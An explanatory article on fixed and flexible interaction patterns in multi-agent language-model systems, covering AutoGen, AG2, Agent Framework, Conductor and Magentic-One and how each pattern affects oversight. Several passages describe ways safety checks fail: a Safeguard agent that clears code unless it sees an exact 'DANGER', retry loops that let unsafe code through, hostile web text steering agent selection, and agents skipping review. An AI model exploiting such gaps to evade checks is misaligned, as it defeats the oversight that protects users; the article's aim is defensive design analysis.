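# Fixed and flexible interaction patterns in multi-agent AI systems, and what they mean for safety

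## What an interaction pattern is

In a multi-agent AI system, several language models, each with its own job, work on one task by sending each other messages. One model might plan a piece of software while a second writes the code and a third tests it. Every such system needs rules for which model works when and which others get messages about that work. These rules are the system's interaction pattern. A programmer can write all of them before the system starts, or let a language model decide some of them during the task.

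The choice between fixed and flexible patterns affects safety because these systems can run code, search the web and, if allowed, change files or send mail. When a programmer fixes the order of the steps, other people can inspect it before the system runs. When a model picks the steps, the system can respond to unforeseen situations, but it can also do things nobody planned. Which arrangement is safer, and for what kind of work, is an open question.

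### From a chatbot to a group of agents

With an ordinary chatbot, one person writes to one model. The person reads each reply and decides what to do about it, so nothing happens between messages unless a human wants it to. Before each reply, the surrounding program gives the model the conversation so far, and the model produces the next piece of text. Whatever the program gives it is the model's context, and the model can use only that context and what it learned in training.

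An agent is a language model with a role ("you test code"), a memory of messages and, usually, tools. A tool is a function in ordinary program code, such as a web search. To use it, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format with the function's name and the search terms. The program then runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. Because the program acts on tool calls, a mistake in the model's text can have real-world effects.

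In a multi-agent system, the output of one agent becomes the input of another, and whatever passes between them is a message. Each agent may have a separate context, so that it receives only what the others send it, or all the agents may read a single thread, which is then their shared context. Because no person is sending each message, the system needs an orchestrator, which selects the agent that acts next. The orchestrator can be a short program or another language model. A run is one execution of the system on one task, from first message to last, and a trace is the full record of the run's messages and actions.

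AutoGen, a software framework from Microsoft Research and several universities, made a two-agent version of this its standard example. An assistant agent writes a short program to solve the user's problem. A second agent, the "user proxy", stands in for the person. It asks the human for input or, if there is none, runs the assistant's code and sends back the output or the error message. The assistant then tries again, and the exchange repeats until the job is finished. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, ran this pair on the 5,000 competition-style test problems of the MATH dataset, and it solved 69.48% of them, against 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. The pair could also run code, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from having two agents. The researchers blame the failures of CAMEL, a rival multi-agent system, mainly on its lack of tools, which suggests that the gain came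 more from running code.

AutoGen also uses a broader definition of an agent than the one above. A user proxy need not contain a language model, and a person or a plain code runner counts as an agent as long as they can send and receive messages.

### Five choices

An interaction pattern consists of five choices: which agents exist, who may message whom, who acts next, what each agent sees, and what ends the run.

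Microsoft (2026) introduces its Agent Framework, a successor to AutoGen, with nearly the smallest possible multi-agent system. A copywriter agent drafts an advertising line, and a reviewer agent comments on it. If the copywriter then revises the line in a third turn, the example shows all five choices. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the other four the same.

| Choice | Fixed version | Flexible version |
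|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist | A copywriter and a general reviewer, every time | A model reads the request and creates a reviewer to suit it, say a lawyer for a medicine advert |
| Who may message whom | The two agents write only to each other | A model decides for each job whether the reviewer may also write to the client |
| Who acts next | Copywriter, reviewer, copywriter | After each turn a model picks one of the two |
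| What each sees | The reviewer gets the draft and nothing else | A model picks parts of the client's brief to send along with the draft |
| What ends the run | The third turn | The reviewer declares the line good enough |

Five choices with two settings each give 32 combinations, and a developer could build most of them. The choices do depend slightly on one another. If a model creates an agent halfway through a run, the system needs at least a rule for connecting new agents, so that the agent can send messages. An agent that never receives a message has nothing to act on, whatever the order of turns.

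A system's topology is the map of who can message whom. A pattern is fixed if its agents, topology and order of turns are all set before the run and none of them depends on a model's choice. It is flexible if a model chooses at least one of these during the run. A pattern can therefore be fixed even if a reviewer can stop the work early or a model trims what another agent reads, though both matter for oversight.

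The constrained pattern lies between the two. A model chooses, but only among moves that code allows. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) gives a loose example. The developer specifies a researcher agent and a coder agent, puts a manager agent over them, and caps the work at ten rounds, three stalls and two restarts. Within those caps, Microsoft says, the manager decides everything between the goal and the answer. The manager, itself a language model, plans the task, assigns the pieces, checks progress after each round and rewrites the plan when the team gets stuck.

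The border between constrained and fixed patterns can be blurry. Suppose program code sends the advertising line back to the copywriter whenever the reviewer writes "reject". A programmer wrote that branch, but a model's text determines whether the run takes it. On a strict reading the pattern is constrained, but many developers would still call it fixed because they can draw every possible path beforehand.

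### Control flow in code and in plain English

In older software, these rules were always written in program code. Wu and colleagues proposed another approach, "conversation programming", which splits a multi-agent program into computation (what each agent does to produce its reply) and control flow (the order in which those computations happen, and under what conditions). A developer can write the control flow in code, in natural language, or in both.

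By default, an agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender unless a stopping condition holds. Two such agents will exchange messages indefinitely without a separate module to control them, so the developer's work is to shape the replies.

Developers can write part of an interaction pattern in English. Under AutoGen's standard instructions, the assistant must fix its code when the last result was an error and reply "TERMINATE" once everything is done, which halts the program. A programmer would normally write this in code, as a loop with an exit condition. Other controls are written in Python, the programming language AutoGen uses, such as the maximum number of automatic replies and the points at which a human must give input.

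Control can also pass between code and a language model during a run. A Python reply function can query a language model and act on the answer. A model can also request a function, whose code can start a conversation with additional agents. This second route is one way AutoGen supports flexible patterns, because the model decides from the state of the conversation whether those agents take part. Another is the group chat, in which a manager picks each speaker.

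A program will enforce a cap on replies written in code, but a model may not follow an instruction written in English. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models "do not follow all the instructions perfectly", so a designer needs other mechanisms to catch the exceptions. In their chess demonstration, two players, each a model or a person, propose moves in ordinary language, and a third "board" agent checks every move against the rules and demands a new one if it is illegal. When the researchers removed the board agent and told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games. Chess is a toy example, but the same risk applies to any rule that exists only as a sentence in a prompt.

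### What "static" and "decentralised" mean

The AutoGen paper is also the source of a much simpler division. In a table comparing their framework with its rivals, Wu and colleagues define a static pattern as one in which "agent topology remains unchanged regardless of different inputs". They file four systems under that heading:

- multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model argue over an answer in a set order;
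- CAMEL, in which chat agents play roles and talk a task through;
- BabyAGI, a script in which one agent creates tasks, another ranks them and a third carries them out;
- MetaGPT, which gives models the various jobs in a software company.

AutoGen alone gets the label "flexible", by which they mean that it supports both static and dynamic patterns.

The makers of one product wrote this table comparing it with its competitors, so it may favour their own product. They do say that the other projects were changing and that their remarks might hold only at the time of writing. The label also describes what a framework permits, so an AutoGen application in which two agents simply take turns is as static as anything in the other columns. A static pattern can still produce open-ended behaviour. BabyAGI's agents always act in the same order, but a model writes the task list, so nobody knows in advance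 what the system will be working on later.

A deeper problem is that the paper defines "static" in two ways. The table's definition is based on topology, while the discussion of BabyAGI refers to "a predefined order of agent communication". The two definitions usually agree, but they classify a group chat differently. Everyone reads the same thread for the whole run, so the topology never changes and the chat is static by the table's definition. But a model picks the next speaker after every message, so the order is not predefined, and the paper itself calls this "dynamic group chat". When a source calls a system static, it is worth checking whether the word refers to the connections, the order or both.

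"Decentralised" is used even less consistently. Wu and colleagues apply it to the automatic-reply mechanism because no special module controls the flow, so even two agents that exchange messages in rigid alternation count as decentralised. A year later, Microsoft's *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* (2024) contrasted "decentralized" workflows with deterministic, ordered ones, which makes the word nearly a synonym for flexible. The same redesign moved message delivery into a central component, so a system could have decentralised decisions but centralised message delivery. Older research on multi-agent systems, from before language models, tends to use the word to mean that no agent is in charge of the others.

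### Early warnings

Wu and colleagues promoted flexibility but were fairly frank about its risks. They wrote that adding agents "and other degrees of freedom" could help with harder problems but could also bring new safety challenges that needed further study. In an appendix on future work, they added that people may find workflows difficult to log and adjust as they grow, and that without proper tools for tracking and debugging, the result could be "incomprehensible, unintelligible chatter among agents".

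They also called for care with fully autonomous runs, in which no human takes part. Such systems would need fail-safes against cascading failures, where one agent's error becomes the next agent's starting point, and against exploitation by outsiders. They listed reward hacking (a system scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted) and maintaining human oversight as further concerns. In their ethics statement, they singled out agents that change things outside the conversation, for example by installing software packages.

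The practical advice is for developers to begin with a simple topology and a human in every round, and to remove the human only once success on a small scale has made them confident. Someone worried about cascading failures would dispute that small-scale success is a good guide to large-scale safety.

These warnings were predictions. None of the paper's six applications measures how an error spreads through a group of agents or compares the safety of static and dynamic patterns. The closest is a test on simulated household chores, in which a planning agent and an executing agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same mistake. An extra agent can also help fix such errors. Adding a third agent that stepped in with common-sense reminders, such as the need to find an object before using it, raised performance by 15% on average.

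### From AutoGen to Agent Framework

AutoGen's first public preview came out in September 2023, according to AG2, a project that later split from AutoGen. After a year of use, Microsoft reported that developers liked agents that chat, but some now wanted "predictable, ordered workflows", and many found teams of agents hard to debug. Microsoft (2025) rewrote the framework from scratch and launched the new version on 17 January as AutoGen 0.4. In this version, agents are separate components that react to events, and a central component delivers every message, so a person trying to follow a run has one place to look.

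AG2 had already split from the project in November 2024 to continue from the original code. Volunteers now maintain it, and its administrators are Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of the AutoGen paper's authors. In tutorials and papers, "AutoGen" may therefore refer to the original design, the rewrite or the fork, which behave differently.

Microsoft (2025) announced Agent Framework on 1 October, merging AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for business software. Its core is a graph in which the developer defines the steps and the connections that carry data between them. The new framework also changes a default that affects what each agent sees, the fourth of the five choices. According to Microsoft's migration guide, an AutoGen assistant remembers earlier conversations by default, whereas an agent in the new framework starts each call with no memory of them unless the developer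 passes the history along.

Microsoft's *AutoGen* is now in maintenance mode, according to its repository. It will get no new features, and the community will manage it. In October 2025, Microsoft promised that AutoGen would "remain supported" while most investment went elsewhere, and it now describes Agent Framework as AutoGen's "direct successor". At the time of the merger, the maintainer Eric Zhu promised critical bug fixes and security patches in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*. Anyone still using AutoGen for something important may want to find out who now supplies them.

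Microsoft's Agent Framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026. The Python package containing its five ready-made patterns followed on 8 July, and all five have since been stable in both of the framework's languages, Python and .NET. In the sequential pattern, agents work one after another, and in the concurrent pattern, they work at the same time. The handoff pattern lets an agent pass control to another. Group chat puts all the agents in one conversation, and in the "magentic" pattern, a manager plans the work. Microsoft recommends the sequential and concurrent patterns for work that "should stay deterministic", which here means that the order of the steps is fixed, though what the models write at each step may vary.

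## Sequences, rounds and graphs set in advance

In the four common fixed patterns, agents work one after another, take turns in repeated rounds, work in parallel, or follow a branching graph. The patterns differ mainly in what each agent sees and how the run ends.

### The sequence

In a sequence, the first agent gets the task, and each later agent gets the previous one's output. The last agent's output is the result, and the run stops there because the program has no more agents to start. OpenAI's *Agent orchestration* gives the example of writing a blog post, where one step does the research and later steps write an outline, draft the post, criticise it and improve it.

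Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this prompt chaining and recommends it for jobs that split cleanly into fixed subtasks. Each call to the model is then easier, so the answer should be more accurate, but the user waits longer. The developer can also add a check in ordinary code between two steps, to stop a bad outline from reaching the agent that writes the post. Microsoft (2025) describes a similar check in Agent Framework, where the program validates each output before passing it on. Code can easily confirm that a field contains a number, but confirming that the number is correct is much harder.

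A diagram of a sequence doesn't show how much each agent reads. According to Microsoft, each agent in an Agent Framework sequence by default gets the previous agent's full conversation, both what that agent received and what it wrote, but the developer can pass on only the responses. The full conversation lets a late agent compare the draft with the original request, but the agent also reads the earlier agents' mistakes. If it gets only the responses, it reads fewer of those mistakes but may never see what the user asked for.

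The choice of which earlier outputs an agent sees affects the other fixed patterns too. Microsoft's *Conductor* (2026) introduces a free tool for writing fixed patterns, in which an agent can see all earlier outputs (the default), only the last one, or only those the developer names. The tool's makers found that this choice mattered more than they had expected. They mention how hard it is to debug a workflow when the output of step 2 influences step 4 for no apparent reason.

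### The round-robin

In a round-robin, agents speak in the order of a list, then start again from the top. AG2's *Orchestration Patterns* describes this as one of several ways to run a group chat, so each agent reads the user's message and everything the earlier speakers wrote. The output is the conversation itself.

A circular order has no last step, so something else has to end the run. AG2's example stops after ten rounds. In AutoGen's ready-made teams, documented in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*, a developer can set a stopping condition or a maximum number of turns. Both are optional and off by default, so the conversation has no planned end unless the developer sets at least one of them.

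AG2's example also shows the pattern's main weakness, which is that an agent can't choose who speaks next. A user writes that their laptop keeps shutting down. The list contains a triage agent, a general support agent and a technical agent, in that order. The triage agent has instructions to send technical problems to the technical agent, but the general agent speaks next anyway. A developer can add a handoff rule that overrides the rotation, but in AG2's version a language model determines whether the question is technical, so the pattern is no longer fully fixed.

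The rotation wastes only one turn here, but a longer list could waste many. AG2 recommends the round-robin for work where every agent should contribute each time, such as a debate between several copies of a model.

### Parallel agents

The program can also give work to several agents at once, without any of them seeing what the others are writing. Anthropic calls this "sectioning" when each agent gets a different part of the job and "voting" when they all get the same job. Program code or another agent then combines the results. In one Conductor example, three research agents cover academic, web and technical sources, and a "synthesizer" agent turns their findings into one answer.

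The parallel stage normally ends when every agent has replied, so the developer must decide what happens if one fails. Conductor can stop everything at the first failure, continue with the replies that arrived, or require all the agents to succeed. Continuing is often sensible, but the final report may then use only two of three sources, and its reader won't know unless the developer has made sure the gap is noted there.

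With voting, the developer also sets how many votes a decision needs. In an invented example, three agents check a program for security flaws. Each catches a flaw 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound programs, and their errors are independent. If one vote is enough to reject the program, the group catches 99.2% of flaws but also rejects 27.1% of sound programs. If rejection takes two votes, it catches 89.6% of flaws and rejects only 2.8% of sound programs. Three copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from voting would be smaller in practice.

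### The graph

A graph can combine all these shapes. Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* describes AutoGen's version, in which each node is an agent and each edge is a path the work may take. Some edges have conditions. The run begins at the nodes that no edge leads into and ends when no nodes are left to execute. The same settings as in a sequence determine what each agent sees, and the result comes from whichever agent acts last.

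Conductor's example is a loop of two agents. An architect writes a design document, and a reviewer reads it and returns a score and a yes-or-no field called "approved". The program then checks the possible next steps in order and takes the first whose condition holds. If "approved" is true, the run ends. Otherwise, the work goes back to the architect. Since the reviewer might never approve, Conductor lets the developer limit the number of rounds and the total time. In the printed example, the reviewer returns only those two fields, so the architect would apparently learn its score but not what was wrong.

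Because the whole graph exists before the run, software can inspect it. Conductor has a command that finds unreachable agents and references to things that don't exist. Another option previews the plan without calling any model.

### Branches that depend on a verdict

Microsoft calls Conductor's routing deterministic, and the same value in the "approved" field does always lead to the same next step. But a language model fills in that field, and it might approve a design in one run and reject the same design in another.

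Conductor also supports branches that don't depend on a model's judgment. A step can run a project's automated tests, and the program can choose the next step from the result. The model still affects the branch because it wrote the code being tested, but it doesn't decide whether the code passed, provided it can't edit the tests.

In practice, many branches depend on an agent's judgment. In one Microsoft tutorial, an agent labels incoming email as spam or legitimate, and the program sends each message to the matching handler. *Agent orchestration* likewise suggests having an agent sort a task into a category and letting code pick the next agent based on that category. Such branches are hard to classify as either fixed or constrained patterns.

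Wu and colleagues built a question-answering system with such a branch. One agent finds passages in a collection of documents, and another answers from them. If the passages don't contain the answer, the second agent is told to write "UPDATE CONTEXT", and the program fetches the next batch. This repeats until the agent answers or the documents run out. About 19.4% of the questions triggered the branch.

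A branch in code is the safer choice when code can check the condition, such as whether a spending limit has been reached or a test has failed. Judging whether a design is good requires a model or a person.

### OptiGuide, a fixed route with a safety check

OptiGuide answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. It writes code for a solver, a program that finds the best plan within a set of constraints. Wu and colleagues rebuilt it in AutoGen with three agents: a Commander, a Writer and a Safeguard.

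1. The Commander passes the question to the Writer.
2. The Writer produces a line of code that sets shipments on that route to zero.
3. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, which judges whether it is safe to run. Malicious code and code that leaks information both count as unsafe.
4. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and sends the output to the Writer.
5. The Writer explains the result in plain words, for example that total costs would rise by 10.5%, and the Commander passes this on to the user.

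If the Safeguard flags the code or the code crashes, the Commander returns it to the Writer with an explanation, and the Writer tries again. The loop continues until the user has an answer or time runs out.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared this design with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety, on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate Safeguard raised the F-1 score for spotting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

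F-1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged programs that are unsafe, and recall (R), the share of unsafe programs that get flagged. The formula is 2PR/(P + R). Because it treats the two measures equally, the score doesn't show whether a checker's errors are missed unsafe programs or false alarms, which matters for safety. A checker with perfect precision and 80% recall misses a fifth of the unsafe programs, yet it scores 0.89, the same as a checker with 80% precision and perfect recall, which misses none.

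The experiment compares one agent with several, not a fixed route with a flexible one, so it is evidence for giving the safety check to a separate agent. Anthropic also reports from experience that screening requests with a second model tends to work better than asking one model to answer and screen at once. In the experiment, the gain was much smaller with the stronger model, and both models are now very old, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

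With a fixed route, no agent can skip the check. AG2 publishes a newer version of OptiGuide as a tutorial, but it is a re-implementation, so the 2023 results don't apply to it directly. That program runs the solver code in only one place, after the Safeguard replies. Neither the Writer nor a user can persuade the Commander to skip the check, because a programmer, not a model, set the order of the steps.

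But the Safeguard is a language model, and it can still mistake dangerous code for safe code. AG2's program makes this a bit worse. It prompts the Safeguard to reply with one word, SAFE or DANGER, but then checks only for DANGER in capital letters and goes ahead if it isn't there. An empty reply, "Danger" or "I'm not sure" would therefore count as clearance. Requiring the exact word SAFE would prevent this.

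The tutorial also seems to contain a bug. The Safeguard examines the Writer's new code, but as written, the function that runs code afterwards uses a different variable with the same name, so it runs the original supply-chain program instead. That looks harmless here, since the developers supplied the original program, but in another system the same mistake could make the check worthless.

Retries create a further risk. AG2's version allows three after a red flag, so the Safeguard may judge four attempts at the same question. If the user's request is itself unsafe and the Safeguard misses unsafe code 10% of the time, the chance that it approves at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. This again assumes independent errors, but a loop that repeats until the checker approves the code will generally let through more unsafe code than a single check would.

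### The developers' case for fixed patterns

*Building effective agents*, which Anthropic published in December 2024, makes the best-known argument for fixed patterns. It divides systems into "workflows", in which predefined code paths direct the models, and "agents", in which models direct their own steps and use of tools. (This meaning of "agent" is narrower than usual, since a workflow can also contain several models with roles and tools.) Anthropic argues that workflows offer "predictability and consistency" for well-defined tasks. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more, their errors can compound, and the developer must trust their decisions to some degree.

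But Anthropic's workflows include a design in which a central model decides how to split up the task, hands the pieces to other models and combines the results. That design is flexible in at least one respect, so Anthropic's preference for workflows is not quite a preference for fixed patterns.

OpenAI makes a similar case in *Agent orchestration*. Directing agents through code makes a system "more deterministic and predictable, in terms of speed, cost and performance", while letting a model direct them suits open-ended tasks. Developers can mix the two. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises checking first that the job needs an agent, because otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". That could mean ordinary software with no language model.

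Both companies also warn against unnecessary complexity, and even a fixed pattern can be more complex than it needs to be. Anthropic thinks one well-prepared model call is enough for many applications. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent, since each additional agent adds prompts to maintain and traces to read.

In its announcement of Conductor, Microsoft makes the most forceful argument for setting routes in advance. If a language model directs the others, every routing decision takes time and costs money, and the route can change from one run to the next. Routing in code uses no model calls, and colleagues can review the workflow file line by line before anyone runs it. Conductor also lets developers add human approval as a separate step in the graph.

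The arguments about cost and inspection are hard to dispute, since they follow from how the systems work. The claim that fixed patterns perform more reliably is empirical, and none of these documents includes an experiment that tests it. Anthropic instead cites its work with dozens of teams, and Microsoft cites its own projects. The companies have no simple commercial interest in fixed patterns, because they all offer flexible ones too. For example, OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a test feature in which one model creates and coordinates others by itself.

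### Tasks the designer did not foresee

The main objection to a fixed route is that it works only for the tasks its designer had in mind. When Wu and colleagues gave a maths problem to MetaGPT, a system that assigns models the jobs in a software company, it started developing software to address the problem and most of the time failed to solve it. Its route led from a request to a piece of software, and apparently no agent along the way could stop and solve the problem directly.

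Developers of a rival system ran this preliminary test. MetaGPT, a 2023 system, was not designed for maths, so it was arguably the wrong tool. But users also give systems unsuitable tasks, and a system with a fixed pattern may then complete every step in order and still produce something useless.

One remedy is to start with a sorting step that sends each request to a suitable route. This helps only with the categories the designer anticipated, so there should also be a route for everything else, ideally to a human. Conductor's approval steps could serve this purpose, since they pause the run, show a person the options and continue according to the answer. An unusual request would then cause a delay instead of a bad result, as long as the sorting step recognises it as unusual.

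Microsoft answers that branches and loops "cover more ground than you'd expect". The question-answering system supports this to some extent. Its designers couldn't know which questions would need a second search, but they knew that some would, and one loop was enough to handle them all. Designers can't plan this way for some other tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a change to a large program, where the number of files to edit, and what to do in each, depends on the request. Microsoft also says that if the steps of a task have to change with what the system finds along the way, a model should decide what comes next.

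Wu and colleagues, who promote flexible patterns, concede in turn that a one-way pipeline built with other tools can handle tasks that need no back-and-forth. The two camps therefore agree on the principle but disagree about how many real tasks have a structure that someone can write down beforehand. Microsoft says that many of the most useful ones do, and gives review loops, research pipelines and plan-then-build jobs as examples. Software engineers know those jobs unusually well, so the share may be lower in other fields.

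## Patterns in which a model picks the next agent

When nobody can specify the steps of a task in advance, a developer can let a model choose the next agent as the work proceeds. In a group chat, a manager chooses after every message, while with handoffs the current agent chooses. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system from Microsoft, in which an orchestrator writes a plan, picks agents to carry it out and rewrites the plan when the work stalls.

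### The group chat manager

A group chat repeats three steps. The manager selects a speaker, the speaker replies, and the manager broadcasts the reply to all the other agents.

AG2's *GroupChat*, a guide for developers, shows this with a team that plans lessons for a fourth-grade class. A teacher agent sets the topic, a planner writes the lesson plan, a reviewer compares it with the curriculum and recommends up to three changes, and the teacher approves the final version. In the guide's sample run, the teacher asks for a lesson on the solar system. The manager picks the planner, then the reviewer, then the planner again for a revision, and finally the teacher, who replies "DONE!". The chat ends when a message from the teacher contains that word or, by default, after ten rounds.

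To pick a speaker, the program sends a model the agents' names and descriptions, the whole thread, and an instruction to choose who comes next. According to AG2's reference pages, the default prompt begins "You are in a role play game" and instructs the model to return only a role. The developer writes the descriptions, which can be as short as the planner's, "Creates or revises lesson plans." If an agent has no description, the manager gets that agent's instructions instead, which may be less useful for choosing a speaker because the developer wrote them to guide the agent's work.

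The choice therefore depends on the developer's brief descriptions of the agents and on what the agents have written so far. An agent may have copied text from a web page into the thread, so hostile text on that page could influence the choice. The other agents don't receive the descriptions by default, so the planner may have no information about the reviewer until the reviewer posts a message. A developer can change this with a setting that introduces all the agents at the start.

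AutoGen's 2025 rewrite has its own version, described in Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*. The loop is much the same, but by default no agent can speak twice in a row. In the example, a planning agent, a web search agent and a data analyst answer a question about basketball statistics. The developer tells the selecting model to make sure the planner has assigned tasks before the others start, but this rule is only written in the prompt, not enforced in code. Microsoft advises against putting too many such rules in the prompt. It suggests that a developer who keeps adding conditions for each agent consider writing the selection in code or splitting up the task.

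Choosing which agent speaks next also doesn't control what that agent does. The guide shows two runs on the same question, and in the second, code makes the planner speak after every specialist. The search agent's instructions allow only one search at a time. It follows them in the first run but sends two searches at once in the second. This is harmless for a question about basketball, but a manager that only picks the next speaker can't prevent it.

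### When the manager names nobody, or several agents

A model may answer the selection prompt with no name or with several, so the program needs a rule for unusable answers. AG2 and Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat* document the same procedure for the original group chat:

1. The program opens a separate chat between two agents, a selector and a validator, and copies the group's messages into it.
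2. If the selector's answer contains exactly one agent's name, that agent speaks next.
3. If the answer contains several names or none, the program asks again. The new message gives the model some rules for settling on a name. It should prefer the agent it wrote as ("As the..."), then the one it called "next", then the first one it mentioned.
4. By default, the program asks again at most twice. If there is still no single name, the next agent in the developer's list speaks.

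So a flexible group chat can turn into a round-robin for one turn, and the outcome then depends on the order in which the developer listed the agents. The lesson team's list is teacher, planner, reviewer. If the selection fails after the planner's draft, the reviewer speaks next, as it should. If the reviewer were listed before the planner, the draft would presumably go straight to the teacher without a review. Listing each checker directly after the agent it checks takes no extra work and makes this failure safer.

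Looking for names is a crude way to read the selector's answer. If the answer were "Anyone but reviewer_agent", the program would apparently call on the reviewer, because the answer contains exactly one name. By default, the program also doesn't print the selector's answers, so someone reading the conversation afterwards may not be able to tell a deliberate choice from a fallback.

The rewritten AutoGen seems to handle repeated failure differently. In *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback*, the GitHub user extrasmall0 quotes code that returns the previous speaker once the model has used up its attempts, even if the developer has barred agents from speaking twice in a row. This is one contributor's bug report, attached to a proposed fix that was still open, but the quoted lines are fairly clear. In the lesson team, the planner would keep getting turns until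 the selector succeeded or something else stopped the run.

### The 12-task pilot

Wu and colleagues tested whether the wording of the selection prompt matters. They wrote 12 complex tasks. One was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest, then save the result to a file. The group chat had four members: a user proxy for human input, an engineer to write the code, a critic to review it and an executor to run it.

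One version of the group used a role-play prompt to select speakers. Another used a task-based prompt that joined the role information, the chat history and the next speaker's task. The researchers also ran the tasks with a two-agent team, an assistant and a user proxy.

| Result on 12 tasks | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
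| Tasks solved, GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Average model calls, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Average model calls, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Termination failures, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination failures, GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The role-play prompt solved two more tasks than the task-based prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo and three more with GPT-4. It needed slightly more model calls in both cases, and neither prompt had any termination failures (runs that didn't end properly). The paper claims that the role-play prompt led to fewer model calls and fewer termination failures, but this is true only in comparison with the two-agent team.

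Twelve tasks is also a very small sample. If the two prompts were equally good, there would still be about a 32% chance of a gap at least as large as 11 against 8, by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Even so, the role-play wording remains the default in AG2's documentation.

The two-agent team takes turns in a fixed order, so the pilot is also a small comparison of a fixed pattern with a flexible one. The flexible group solved one or two more tasks and was much better at stopping. But it also had a critic, which the two-agent team lacked, and that could explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the manager picked the critic.

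### One task, two routes

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the reviewer in AG2's lesson team also checks whether classroom activities are safe. The teacher asks for a lesson on solar eclipses because there will be a partial eclipse that week. The planner's draft suggests taking the children outside to watch it through sunglasses, which would not protect their eyes.

In the first run, the draft ends with "Comments are welcome." The manager's prompt describes the reviewer as the agent that comments on lesson plans, so the manager picks the reviewer to go next. The reviewer objects to the sunglasses, and the planner replaces them with certified eclipse glasses. The manager then picks the teacher, who writes "DONE!".

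In the second run, the draft is identical except that it ends with "Let me know if you're happy with this plan." The teacher has no separate description, so the manager gets the teacher's instructions instead, under which the teacher is to finish when it is happy with a lesson plan. The manager picks the teacher, which gets a well-written plan on the right topic and writes "DONE!". The run ends after three messages with the sunglasses still in the plan.

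Neither choice breaks a rule, and both are reasonable given the thread. The second run produces no error message and is shorter and cheaper than the first, so someone who looked only at cost and completion would prefer it. If the manager called on the reviewer 95% of the time, a school that made one plan per school day would get an unreviewed plan about once every four weeks.

A fixed sequence of planner, reviewer, planner, teacher would never skip the review, but it would send the revised plan to the teacher unchecked, even if the revision had introduced a new hazard. A group chat manager could send the revised plan back to the reviewer. A developer can also keep the manager and use code to stop it from going directly from the planner to the teacher.

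### Handoffs

In a handoff, the active agent decides which agent takes over. A developer can build the handoff as a tool that the agent's model calls to request a transfer. The program then makes the other agent active.

AG2 shows this with the laptop problem from its round-robin example. The triage agent can now make two transfers, each with a condition written in English. One sends the user to the technical agent "when the user query is related to technical issues", and the other sends general questions to the general agent. A model judges which condition holds. Once the chosen agent has replied, a rule in code returns control to the user. If an agent has no valid handoff, the conversation ends.

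In a pure handoff system, each agent picks the next one based on its own context, which may cover only part of the work. No manager reads the whole conversation and makes that choice. Fourney and colleagues call this "peer-to-peer" and mention it as a less centralised alternative to their own design. AG2's version is more centralised than a pure handoff system because its handoffs run inside a managed group chat. A program delivers the messages and can limit the number of rounds (20 in the example), but no separate model picks the next agent.

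The agent doing the work often has the best information about what the work needs next. If the technical agent discovers that the laptop is under warranty, it can transfer the user to an agent that handles returns, provided the developer has set up that handoff. The system also avoids the model call that a manager would need to pick each agent.

The drawback of handoffs is that an agent may decide whether anyone checks its work. In the eclipse example, the planner would choose between the reviewer and the teacher. A group chat manager at least looks at the draft separately, although it may run on the same model and miss the same errors. Two agents may also hand a problem back and forth until the program reaches its limit, if each agent's instructions assign the problem to the other.

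AG2 recommends explicit handoffs for compliance work that needs a specific chain of approvals, and Microsoft suggests trying the pattern "when the routing rules matter". This advice is sound for rules written in code, such as the list of agents that can receive a task, but weaker for conditions that a model judges. If an approval must always happen, the transfer to the approver should be unconditional, like the rule that returns control to the user.

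### Magentic-One's two ledgers

An ordinary group chat manager only names the next speaker. Magentic-One's Orchestrator also plans the work, gives instructions and tracks progress. It directs four other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens files but can't change them, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which has no language model, runs them.

The Orchestrator works in two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop maintains a "task ledger", which holds what is known about the task and the plan for solving it. One test question asks which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. For this, the ledger would have four kinds of entry:

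- facts that the question gives, such as the restriction to cities in the United States;
- facts to look up, such as each president's birthplace;
- facts to work out, such as which of those cities lies farthest west;
- educated guesses, perhaps that the western city is Honolulu.

Labelling guesses as guesses lets the agents use information from the model's training without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then reads its team's descriptions and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to an agent. No agent has to follow the plan exactly, and Fourney and colleagues call it a hint for later steps.

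The inner loop carries out the plan. In each round, the Orchestrator fills in a "progress ledger" by answering five questions:

1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should speak next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent get?

A counter goes up by one each time the team is going in circles or making no progress. When the counter passes a threshold, which was two in the experiments, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop and returns to the outer loop. It considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what it could do differently, then updates the ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents clear their contexts, so they start the new plan without the messages from the failed attempt.

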